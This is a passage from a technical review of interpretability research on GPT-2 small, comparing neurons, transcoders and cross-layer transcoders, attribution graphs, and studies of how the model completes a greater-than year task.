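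$$\frac{f_k}{Z}\,(\tilde e_j \cdot d_k)$$

to the number that enters feature $j$'s ReLU. As before, $Z$ is LayerNorm's denominator, and $\tilde e_j$ is the encoder direction after absorbing the fixed parts of LayerNorm. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the denominator on each prompt and treat it as a constant. The activation $f_k$ depends on the text, but the dot product doesn't.

This answers the question about Polish surnames that SAEs left open. The dot product between a Polish-surname feature and a later feature is the same in every sentence. A researcher can also look up the dot product for an English-surname feature without finding a sentence that contains an English surname.

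Neuron tracing uses the same algebra. If we replace $f_k$ and $d_k$ with a neuron's activation and output vector, and $\tilde e_j$ with another neuron's input weights, we get exactly the term that Knittel and Pfister rank. The difference is that a layer's 3,072 neurons add up to its real output, whereas the features add up to a prediction of it. An earlier layer's full contribution to feature $j$ is

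$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\tilde e_j\cdot \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k f_k\,(\tilde e_j\cdot d_k) + \tilde e_j\cdot b_D + \tilde e_j\cdot \varepsilon(x)\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the transcoder's error, which no feature explains. In return, almost every $f_k$ is exactly zero on a given token, so the sum has far fewer terms.

Attention can carry a feature's output to a later token. To account for this, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed, so that each head becomes a fixed matrix multiplied by an attention weight. They then move $e_j$ backwards through the head's matrix and treat the result as a new encoder direction at the earlier token. To trace a whole circuit, they find the largest contributors to a feature, then the largest contributors to those, keeping only the strongest paths at each step.

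The weights also show which tokens directly activate a feature. Taking the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with every token embedding gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary, called a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

### How well the transcoders imitate GPT-2 small

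Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders and several SAEs at different sparsity penalties. They replaced a feed-forward layer's output with each one's output and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, the GPT-2 small transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B.

This is a good result because the SAEs had an easier task. They received the layer's real output and only had to compress it, while the transcoders had to predict it from the layer's input. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used the same rate for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might do better. They also published the GPT-2 losses only as a graph. Each test replaced a single layer, so the tests give little evidence of how errors build up when a circuit passes through many layers.

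One later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a linear path from the layer's input to its output, so the features only have to represent what a linear map can't. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders offer a better trade-off between interpretability and added loss than SAEs do. The extra path is easy to trace because it is linear, but information can pass along it without activating any feature.

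### Interpreting features without reading the text

If transcoder circuits are informative, researchers should be able to work out what a feature means from its connections alone. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on nine randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They could find out which prompts activated a feature, trace circuits on those prompts, and use anything computed from weights alone, such as de-embeddings. They couldn't read the text of the prompts.

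First-layer features often stand for single words, so seeing which of them were active could reveal much of the prompt. For seven of the nine features, the researchers therefore hid those activations too. They wrote down a guess for each feature and then checked it against the text:

| Guess | What the feature responded to | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
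| The word "All" | As guessed | Success |
| Things said or told in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
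| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader kind of local context | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

On one prompt that strongly activated the semicolon feature, for example, the contributions from the current token came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were all semicolons, and those from earlier tokens came from features for years, surnames and opening brackets. The researchers guessed that the feature marked the semicolon in citations like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the text confirmed it.

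Seven successes out of nine is impressive, but some of the verdicts are generous. One success was correctly predicting that a feature would be mostly uninterpretable. The researchers also judged their own guesses. They worked from prompts where the feature fired strongly, so their guess in the "total estimated" case matched many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones. That feature also depended on many earlier tokens through many attention heads, and those paths were generally harder to interpret.

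The most worrying results come from a follow-up check on two of the features. The researchers compared a feature's activation in the original model with its activation when transcoders replaced all eight earlier feed-forward layers:

| Phrase | Feature | Original model | Earlier layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Leisman, 1976; | Citation semicolon | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| (Leisman 1976; | Citation semicolon | 12.13 | 4.91 |
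| He was caught | "Caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | "Caught" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

Replacing the earlier layers with transcoders removed about 60% of the semicolon feature's activation. For the other feature, the original model distinguished sharply between "caught" as a participle and as an ordinary past tense, and the transcoders lost most of that distinction. The researchers had used the fixed weights to find the right word, but those weights hadn't captured how the model handled the word's grammar. These are only four phrases, but they show that small errors in single layers can together change a feature substantially.

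### Features that write to several layers

A layer-by-layer dictionary can also make a circuit longer than necessary. In GPT-2 and several other models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Since LayerNorm divides by the stream's standard deviation, information from earlier layers fades unless later layers keep strengthening it. Separate transcoders for each layer then need a new feature at every layer to represent the same information.

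To avoid this repetition, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} W_D^{\,m\to \ell}\, f^{\,m}$$

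The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained all the layers together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\,\ell} - \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(x^\ell)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i\rVert\, f_i\big)$$

where $D_i$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder directions laid end to end, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. The tanh function never exceeds 1, so the second term comes closer to counting active features than the usual penalty on their total activation does. They also replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

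An 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Tracing this with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced these to features in the first layer and shortened the average path from the prompt to the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The drawback of a transcoder is its very large dictionary of features. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that the interpretability company Goodfire trained for GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in total, with an L0 of 79.

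Each encoder or decoder matrix contains 49,152 × 768, or 37.7 million, weights. The first layer's features have 12 decoder matrices, the second layer's have 11, and so on down to one, for a total of 78. Adding the 12 encoders makes 90 matrices and about 3.4 billion weights. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, of which 57 million are weights in the feed-forward layers that the CLT imitates. The CLT is therefore about 27 times the size of the whole model and 60 times the size of those layers. A set of separate transcoders with the same number of features would have 24 matrices and 0.9 billion weights.

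Only the features active on a given prompt matter, so the explanation of one prediction can still be short. But the dictionary is large enough to store answers that GPT-2 computes in some other way.

### Full and local replacement

There are two ways to put a CLT into the model. Full replacement removes every feed-forward layer and uses the CLT's predictions instead. Attention works as usual, but each layer receives a slightly wrong input, so errors can build up. Goodfire's CLT achieved 59% token accuracy, which presumably means the replacement model's top prediction matched GPT-2's on 59% of tokens.

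Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, matched the model's top prediction about 50% of the time. They tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

The researchers build a local replacement for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record the CLT's error at every layer and token, and add those errors back as constants. They also hold the attention patterns and LayerNorm denominators at their recorded values. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only because the errors were added back.

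The two models can still respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature in both and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The local model is therefore more reliable for links between nearby layers than for long chains.

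### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the total fixed weight of all direct paths to the target, including paths through the frozen attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to the input of its JumpReLU.

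Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to an output token, that path contributes 0.2. Keeping only the most influential nodes and edges typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

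Even so, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers therefore group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the diagram shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote the matching letters. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" group's activations weakened the later groups, as expected from the graph. In a test on 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature.

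These graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular words. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a graph can show that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head found it by looking for the word after "Aunt". This limitation also matters for GPT-2, since attention heads perform much of the computation in tasks like the Mary-and-John one.

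Many of the fixed weights don't matter in practice because they link features that never fire together, though in principle the weights could describe how features interact on all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens and found these unused links even among the largest 0.0001% of weights. They got more readable lists by weighting each link by how often and how strongly its two features fired together. Dunefsky and colleagues had used a similar average.

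For neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, ranking the inputs by weights alone worked nearly as well as ranking them by Knittel and Pfister's full score. The weights are probably less informative for transcoder features because each feature is inactive on almost all text.

### Did neurons get a fair comparison?

If attribution graphs work with any set of units, does a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train improve on the model's own neurons? Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and separate transcoders with "thresholded neurons", for which they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. They repeated this for a range of thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer active neurons and makes them easier to interpret, but it damages the model more.

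CLTs did better than separate transcoders on every measure, including reconstruction error, L0, and automated interpretability scores. Both did much better than thresholded neurons. To compare the graphs, the researchers chose the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as features from their smallest dictionaries.

Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, running the same gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons instead of CLT features. Nothing would have to be set to zero first, and the neurons to keep would be selected in the pruning step. After thresholding, the neurons no longer reproduce the layer exactly, which is their main advantage. Thresholding also selects neurons by how active they are, but a weakly active neuron may have a large effect on the answer.

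Setting weak activations to zero causes a further problem in GPT-2. An inactive GELU neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, so zeroing thousands of them at once removes a combined contribution that later layers may depend on. A baseline that replaced weak activations with a typical inactive value, as Knittel and Pfister did, would probably score better.

The two groups also measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the model's computation one can keep, on any text, using only readable units. Transcoders should do well at this because their training rewards accurate output from few active features. Arora and colleagues' circuits needed few neurons, but each circuit covered only one behaviour, and many of its neurons could be hard to read.

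Arora and colleagues raise a good objection, but they didn't run the missing comparison either. They measured circuit size using SAEs, and their Dallas example reproduced a CLT result in a different model without comparing the two methods on the same model. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expect that graphs made from raw neurons would yield plenty of insights.

### Right answers by the wrong route

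Neurons are part of the model's mechanism, whereas a transcoder only has to match the layer's outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how even a single-layer transcoder can misrepresent the mechanism. Its toy layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same solution.

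Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole output at once. This was sparser because it used one feature instead of the three that the real method needed. But the original layer did not treat that input specially, so the feature reflected the transcoder's training data instead of the layer. Web text contains many repeated passages, so transcoders for GPT-2 could plausibly learn such features too.

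Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that cross-layer transcoders have an additional incentive to take shortcuts and can skip steps that the model performs. "Unfaithful" here means that the circuit has the wrong intermediate steps, which can happen even when its faithfulness score is perfect.

Their toy model computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. It does this in two layers. The first has four neurons, which detect the two ways in which each pair can differ:

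$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the second layer's output directly. But in the real model, the second layer depends on the first, and cutting that connection breaks the computation. Separate transcoders recovered both steps, because none of their features can both read the first layer's input and write to the second layer's output.

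A commenter on the original LessWrong post suggested testing the shortcut on inputs other than 1 and −1. The shortcut could fail on such inputs. For illustration, consider a lookup table (not the one the CLT learned) with a feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and three similar features for the other cases. Their sum agrees with the real model on all 16 allowed inputs. But if $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the real model gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. The commenter thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange replied that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, as with two ways of multiplying numbers.

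The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which grows little when an active feature writes to more layers. Suppose a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small writes a vector of length 1 to each of the 12 layers. Concatenated, those vectors have length $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, so even without the tanh the penalty would be 3.5 times that for one layer, instead of 12 times. With the tanh, a feature's penalty can never exceed $\lambda$, however many layers it writes to. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds a separate penalty, so training favours doing as much as possible in the early layers.

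### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Lange and colleagues tested this prediction by training CLTs and separate transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the separate transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had a similar number across layers.

This fits their argument, but it would also happen if CLTs worked as intended. If one early feature replaces a chain of repeated features, more features should be active early on and fewer later. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that legitimately persists across layers can look like a shortcut.

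They also compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, which predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the separate transcoders, some late features promoted forms of "sell", and others responded to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features fired as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The CLT had no matching features, and its circuit led almost directly from individual words to the answer. The separate transcoders therefore suggest that the model applies general grammar to a memorised text, while the CLT suggests that it simply looks up the next word.

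The test on new prompts is decent evidence that the verb features represent something real. But the two dictionaries came from different projects, so they may differ for reasons unrelated to writing across layers. Another commenter suggested that the CLT might just have missed a feature in this case. Lange answered that this was the problem being described, since the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features in the middle layers. The researchers accept that they don't know which account of Gemma is correct.

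Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised the general risk. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not show. However, when they altered features and compared the effects with those in the original 18-layer model, CLTs and separate transcoders matched the direction of the effects about equally well. Separate transcoders matched the size of the effects more accurately one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. If CLTs routinely replaced real steps with shortcuts, one might expect them to do clearly worse on this test.

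Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to penalise a feature's decoder directions separately, so that writing to 12 layers incurs 12 times the penalty of writing to one. They hadn't tried this, but a commenter who tried it with Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This suggests that the way the penalty combines decoder directions may not be the main cause. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also make the dictionary much smaller. With a limit of five layers, counting a feature's own, Goodfire's CLT would need 50 decoder matrices instead of 78.

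Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature from his toy example, although the remaining features were slightly distorted. He doesn't think a transcoder should match these responses perfectly in a real model, because if the neurons are in superposition, some of the responses are interference between unrelated features.

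## One GPT-2 task explained three ways

Researchers have used neurons, transcoder features and cross-layer features to explain how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In all three accounts, each unit raises or lowers the scores of certain years, and the answer comes from adding up many of these effects. No single unit compares the two years. Only the cross-layer study reported features that fire for a single start year or that favour even numbers, but this may have as much to do with how the researchers chose which units to examine as with the units themselves.

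### The task and its score

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built the task from a template, using 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and start years between 1102 and 1798. They kept only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "11", so that the model's answer is a single two-digit token. If the start year ends in $s$ and the model gives probability $p_y$ to the two-digit year $y$, the score is

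$$D = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

For example, a model that gives 85% probability to years after 11, 5% to years up to 11, and the rest to other tokens scores 80%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, and its top answer was always a valid year.

A model that answered "99" every time would also score well, so the researchers checked for a sharp cutoff at the start year. The year just after the start got 6 percentage points more probability than the year just before it. GPT-2 also gives more probability to years soon after the start, with probabilities falling after 15 to 20 years. The researchers think this probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in its training data. The score doesn't measure this pattern because it counts all valid years equally.

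### From the start year to the last four layers

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 involved in the task. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen paths. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 11 should then promote years after 01, which lowers the score.

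Most of the direct effect on the logits came from the last four feed-forward layers (8 to 11, counting from 0). These layers can't read the start year directly from its earlier position, so they depend on seven attention heads. The heads attend to the year's last two digits and raise the logit of that same number, which gives the later layers the start year.

Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits for years after the start year. Layer 11 does much the same, but mainly for the next 50 years or so, and layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three. Layer 10 had the largest direct effect. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its path through layer 11.

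When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. When the circuit received 01 and the rest received the real start year, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

### Layer 10, neuron by neuron

The researchers then patched the direct effect of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons separately. Most made almost no difference. To see what the important ones did, they calculated how much each neuron adds to the logit of every possible answer. Ignoring the final LayerNorm, neuron $i$ adds

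$$c_i(s,y) = a_i(s)\,(v_i\cdot t_y)$$

where $a_i(s)$ is its activation for start year $s$, $v_i$ is its output vector, and $t_y$ is the vector that GPT-2 uses to score year $y$. The start year affects only the first factor. It can make the neuron's push stronger or weaker, but it can't change which years the neuron favours over which others. (A slightly negative activation would reverse the push, but GELU keeps such values very small.)

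No single neuron can therefore compute "greater than". Suppose a neuron makes end years in the 60s more likely and those in the 30s less likely. That helps when the start year is 45, but both groups are valid when it is 10, and neither is valid when it is 80.

A sum of neurons is much more flexible than a single neuron. Suppose a 100-by-100 table of start years and answers has 1 wherever the answer is later than the start and −1 everywhere else. The best possible single neuron could account for only 41% of the variance in this table, while the best ten could account for 96%. These are upper limits, because GPT-2's neurons are under more constraints than this calculation assumes. Still, they show why a small group of neurons could produce a fairly good cutoff even though each one is a poor match for the task.

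Each of the three most important neurons raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others, by amounts that depend on the start year. For instance, the third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but has a distinct pattern for the others. Adding up the contributions of the top ten gives an imperfect version of "greater than". With the top 100 or 200, the logits jump consistently just after the start year, and the pattern looks much more like the whole layer's.

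Some important neurons hardly respond to the start year. The fourth most important neuron always raises the scores of later years. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. This can help because nearly all two-digit answers are then wrong, and lowering their scores moves probability to other tokens.

Hanna and colleagues also checked that LayerNorm hadn't distorted these results. They measured the logits before and after patching the top ten neurons, one at a time and as a group, and got the same patterns at a different scale.

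This is a convincing account of how the neurons combine, but the researchers didn't report the model's score with only those ten neurons working, and their ranking covers only direct effects from one layer. Haider and colleagues' learned masks, which covered the whole model, kept roughly a tenth of all neurons on a similar task, so the ten neurons in layer 10 are the most visible part of a larger mechanism.

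### Transcoder features for the same layer

Dunefsky and colleagues reanalysed layer 10 using the transcoder features whose activation varied most across prompts with different start years. These features tend to respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of later years, which resembles what the neurons do. They also share the neurons' limit. Each feature has a single decoder direction, so the start year can change only the size of the feature's contribution.

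The researchers traced the link from the start year to these features through head 9.1 (head 1 of attention layer 9), one of the seven heads in the neuron study. Hanna and colleagues had found that layer 10 relied mostly on feed-forward layers 8 and 9 for this task, so the direct link through the head is probably only part of what drives the features.

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by the variance of their activations. They kept the top units, set the rest to zero, and measured the model's score on the task. With only a few units kept, the model scored higher using features than using neurons. This advantage disappeared at about 24 units because feature 5315 made the model worse at the task. Ranking by variance can select such a feature because a unit that varies a lot may either help or hurt the score.

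The early lead suggests that the transcoder packs more of the layer's work on this task into its top few units. But the comparison was harder on the neurons for several reasons:

- Setting the unused neurons to zero removes their usual slightly negative activations, as in the comparison with thresholded neurons. Inactive features are already at zero.
- Neurons like the fourth one, which pushes towards later years whatever the start year, vary little and so rank low. Features can have this problem too, but a transcoder's bias can absorb some of the constant part of the layer's output.
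- The transcoder has eight features for every neuron, so its top 24 come from a much larger and potentially more specialised set.

A fairer comparison would rank the neurons by their patching effects and replace the rest with their averages. This could change the point where neurons catch up, so 24 may not be the number of units the task needs.

### Cross-layer features

Goodfire studied the task with its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small. The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt about 1711 and selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten highest logits. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and measured how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer.

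Goodfire selected the clearest and most interesting features by hand. They include the following:

| Start years that activate the feature | Answers it raises | Where it fires most strongly in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 | Around later years in lists of dates |
| Nearly all | Above about 15 | Before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
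| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Before larger numbers |
| 11 only | Around 11 | Before numbers under 30, such as times and dates |
| Under 27 | Low numbers in the same range | Before numbers under 31 |
| Odd years | Even numbers | Before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons" |
| No pattern reported | Multiples of five | On punctuation near a 5 |
| Mostly those ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 | Before a 2 in lists and dates |

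The first two are the broad "large number" features. The first influenced the answer "18" most, but it barely depends on the start year. It raises 62 even when the war began in 1790.

Goodfire contrasts these features with Hanna and colleagues' top three neurons, each of which it says shows clear greater-than behaviour. This overstates the difference, because Hanna and colleagues say that no individual neuron computes greater-than, and some of their important neurons are also nearly constant across start years.

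Goodfire also describes the feature that raises low numbers as seemingly wrong for the task. This feature doesn't compute "greater than", but it could help produce GPT-2's actual predictions, which don't simply follow that rule. For a war that began in 1711, low numbers include 12 to 26, which are valid and soon after the start. A feature favouring them could offset the large-number features, which would otherwise push the answer towards the end of the century. The feature that fires for start years 6 to 14 doesn't compute "greater than" either, but it could have the same effect because it raises answers up to about 30 and lowers those above.

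### Why top examples and logit effects disagree

The text that activates a feature most can be misleading about what the feature does on this task. The first large-number feature has much the same logit effects whatever the start year. Its top-activating text suggests instead that it compares dates, because it fires most strongly around the later dates in a chronology, including one in Roman numerals. The feature that fires only for start year 11 on this task is less specific in ordinary text, where it responds before all sorts of numbers under 30.

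Goodfire suggests this may be because the logit calculation evaluates each feature in isolation. It also cautions that the calculation was designed for ordinary transformers and may not apply to CLTs.

The two measures also use different text, which could explain much of the mismatch even if the features don't interact. The top examples come from a large and varied sample, while the logit effects come from about 100 sentences that differ only in the start year. A feature that means "a large number is likely here" could vary in strength across ordinary text but fire almost equally on all these sentences, because a later year correctly completes each one. Similarly, the year-11 feature may respond to several cues for small numbers, but only the 11 occurs in this template.

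The even-number feature needs more caution. Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, which would connect "pros and cons" with answering an odd year with an even one. The evidence is limited to top examples and logit effects, so the feature could instead be polysemantic and respond to the two cases separately. A better test would be to add the feature in other contexts that call for an opposite and suppress it in this one.

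### Differences in design

The studies differ in much more than whether they use neurons or learned features:

| | Hanna and colleagues | Dunefsky and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons | Transcoder features | CLT features |
| Layers searched | Layer 10 | Layer 10 | All 12 |
| Prompts used to choose units | Many | Many | One |
| Basis for choosing units | Effect on the score | Variance of activation | Influence on the ten highest logits |
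| Outputs counted for each unit | Its own layer | Its own layer | Its own and all later layers |

Using one prompt makes narrow features much easier to find. A feature that fires only for start year 11 can be very influential on the prompt about 1711, but averaging over all 97 start years would divide its effect by 97. Any neurons with similarly narrow roles could therefore rank low in Hanna and colleagues' list. Goodfire acknowledges that more prompts might remove some distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. It also expects other prompts to reveal similar features for other start years.

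Only Goodfire reported the even-number and multiples-of-five features, probably because of how each study chose its units. If the war began in 1711, moving probability from 19 to 20 hardly changes Hanna and colleagues' score, because both answers are valid. A neuron that favoured even numbers would therefore look unimportant in their test, however much it affected the choice between valid years. Goodfire chose features for their influence on particular answers, including "20", and the even-number feature ranked sixth for that answer.

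Goodfire places the top feature for "18" in layer 8. If it numbered the features consecutively, with 49,152 in each layer, all the features in the table come from layers 7 to 9 and none from layer 10, which the other two studies examined in detail.

This doesn't mean that GPT-2 finishes the task by layer 9, because a CLT feature in layer 8 can also write to the predicted outputs of layers 9, 10 and 11. To get the logit effects, Goodfire added up all these decoder directions:

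$$c_f(s,y) = a_f(s)\sum_{m=\ell}^{11} d_f^{\,\ell\to m}\cdot t_y$$

where $a_f(s)$ is the feature's activation and $d_f^{\,\ell\to m}$ is the direction that it writes from layer $\ell$ to the output of layer $m$. The start year still affects only the activation, so a CLT feature can't compute "greater than" alone any more than a neuron can. But the sum can credit a layer-8 feature with work that GPT-2 does in layer 10. It can also hide a feature that raises late years in one layer's output and lowers them in another's.

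These extra decoders may be where CLT features differ most from the model's own units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined one CLT for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less closely it matched any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They call this result preliminary, and both models use gated neurons, so we can't assume it applies to GPT-2. Goodfire could check how much the sum matters by plotting the decoder directions for layer 10 alone. That plot would also be easier to compare with the other two studies.

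Only the neuron study mapped the full set of heads that bring in the start year, but that was also a design choice. A CLT graph gives each link between features as a total over all the heads that carry it, and researchers can split that total by head. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-2 on several tasks, including this one, and each graph took several hours. Fine-tuning the model to use only 0.22% of its attention connections reduced the time to minutes, and the links then passed through 3.4 times fewer heads on average. However, the fine-tuned model may not do the task exactly as the original does.

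### Comparison or lookup?

The features with narrow ranges of start years bear on whether GPT-2 represents years in order and compares them or has simply memorised which years come after each start year. Hanna and colleagues left this question open. They found some evidence for an ordered representation, because when they reduced the inputs to the late feed-forward layers to two dimensions, the start years lay in order around a curve. But removing those dimensions had little effect on the model's answers. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

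GPT-2 also makes errors that suggest it has no flexible grasp of order. In a prompt where a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", with YY a two-digit year, it uses the same circuit and again predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism falls somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

Transcoders can produce features that resemble entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds only to start year 11, even when the model uses a more general method than memorisation. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, yet attribution graphs for addition show separate features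 for different combinations of numbers. Training rewards transcoders for preserving the information in a layer, but not for preserving the geometry that relates one number to another.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also note that an attribution graph shows what happened on one prompt rather than a general algorithm. A graph for 57 + 39 doesn't directly explain how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, a graph for 1711 can show that a year-11 feature was active, but not whether GPT-2 has a separate rule for each year.

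The neuron results don't settle the question either, because a sum of broad pushes could implement a memorised table as easily as a comparison. A further test could repeat the CLT analysis with features chosen across all the start years, then suppress the narrow ones in the original model. If the year-11 feature represents a real rule, suppressing it should make the answers for 1711 worse and leave those for 1710 and 1712 mostly unchanged.

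## How well people and tests can read neurons and learned features

The year features in GPT-2's date task looked readable partly because researchers picked the clearest ones. To find out whether features are generally easier to understand than neurons, researchers need to choose units at random and score them all in the same way. Features usually do slightly better on such tests. But the scores are questionable, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features learned from networks with random weights can score almost as well as features from trained ones. Features have less of an advantage when the goal is to change a specific fact stored in the model.

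### Automatic explanations

GPT-2 models have too many neurons to describe by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. A language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. A second step predicts the neuron's activation on each token using only the explanation. An explanation's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations.

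Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) used two simpler tasks. In "detection", a model uses the explanation to pick out passages containing a token that activates the unit. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights fit the explanation. Learned features scored better than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already reported better scores for SAE features than for its comparison methods in Pythia-70M. Scores of this kind are also part of the evidence for preferring skip transcoders to SAEs.

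### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary
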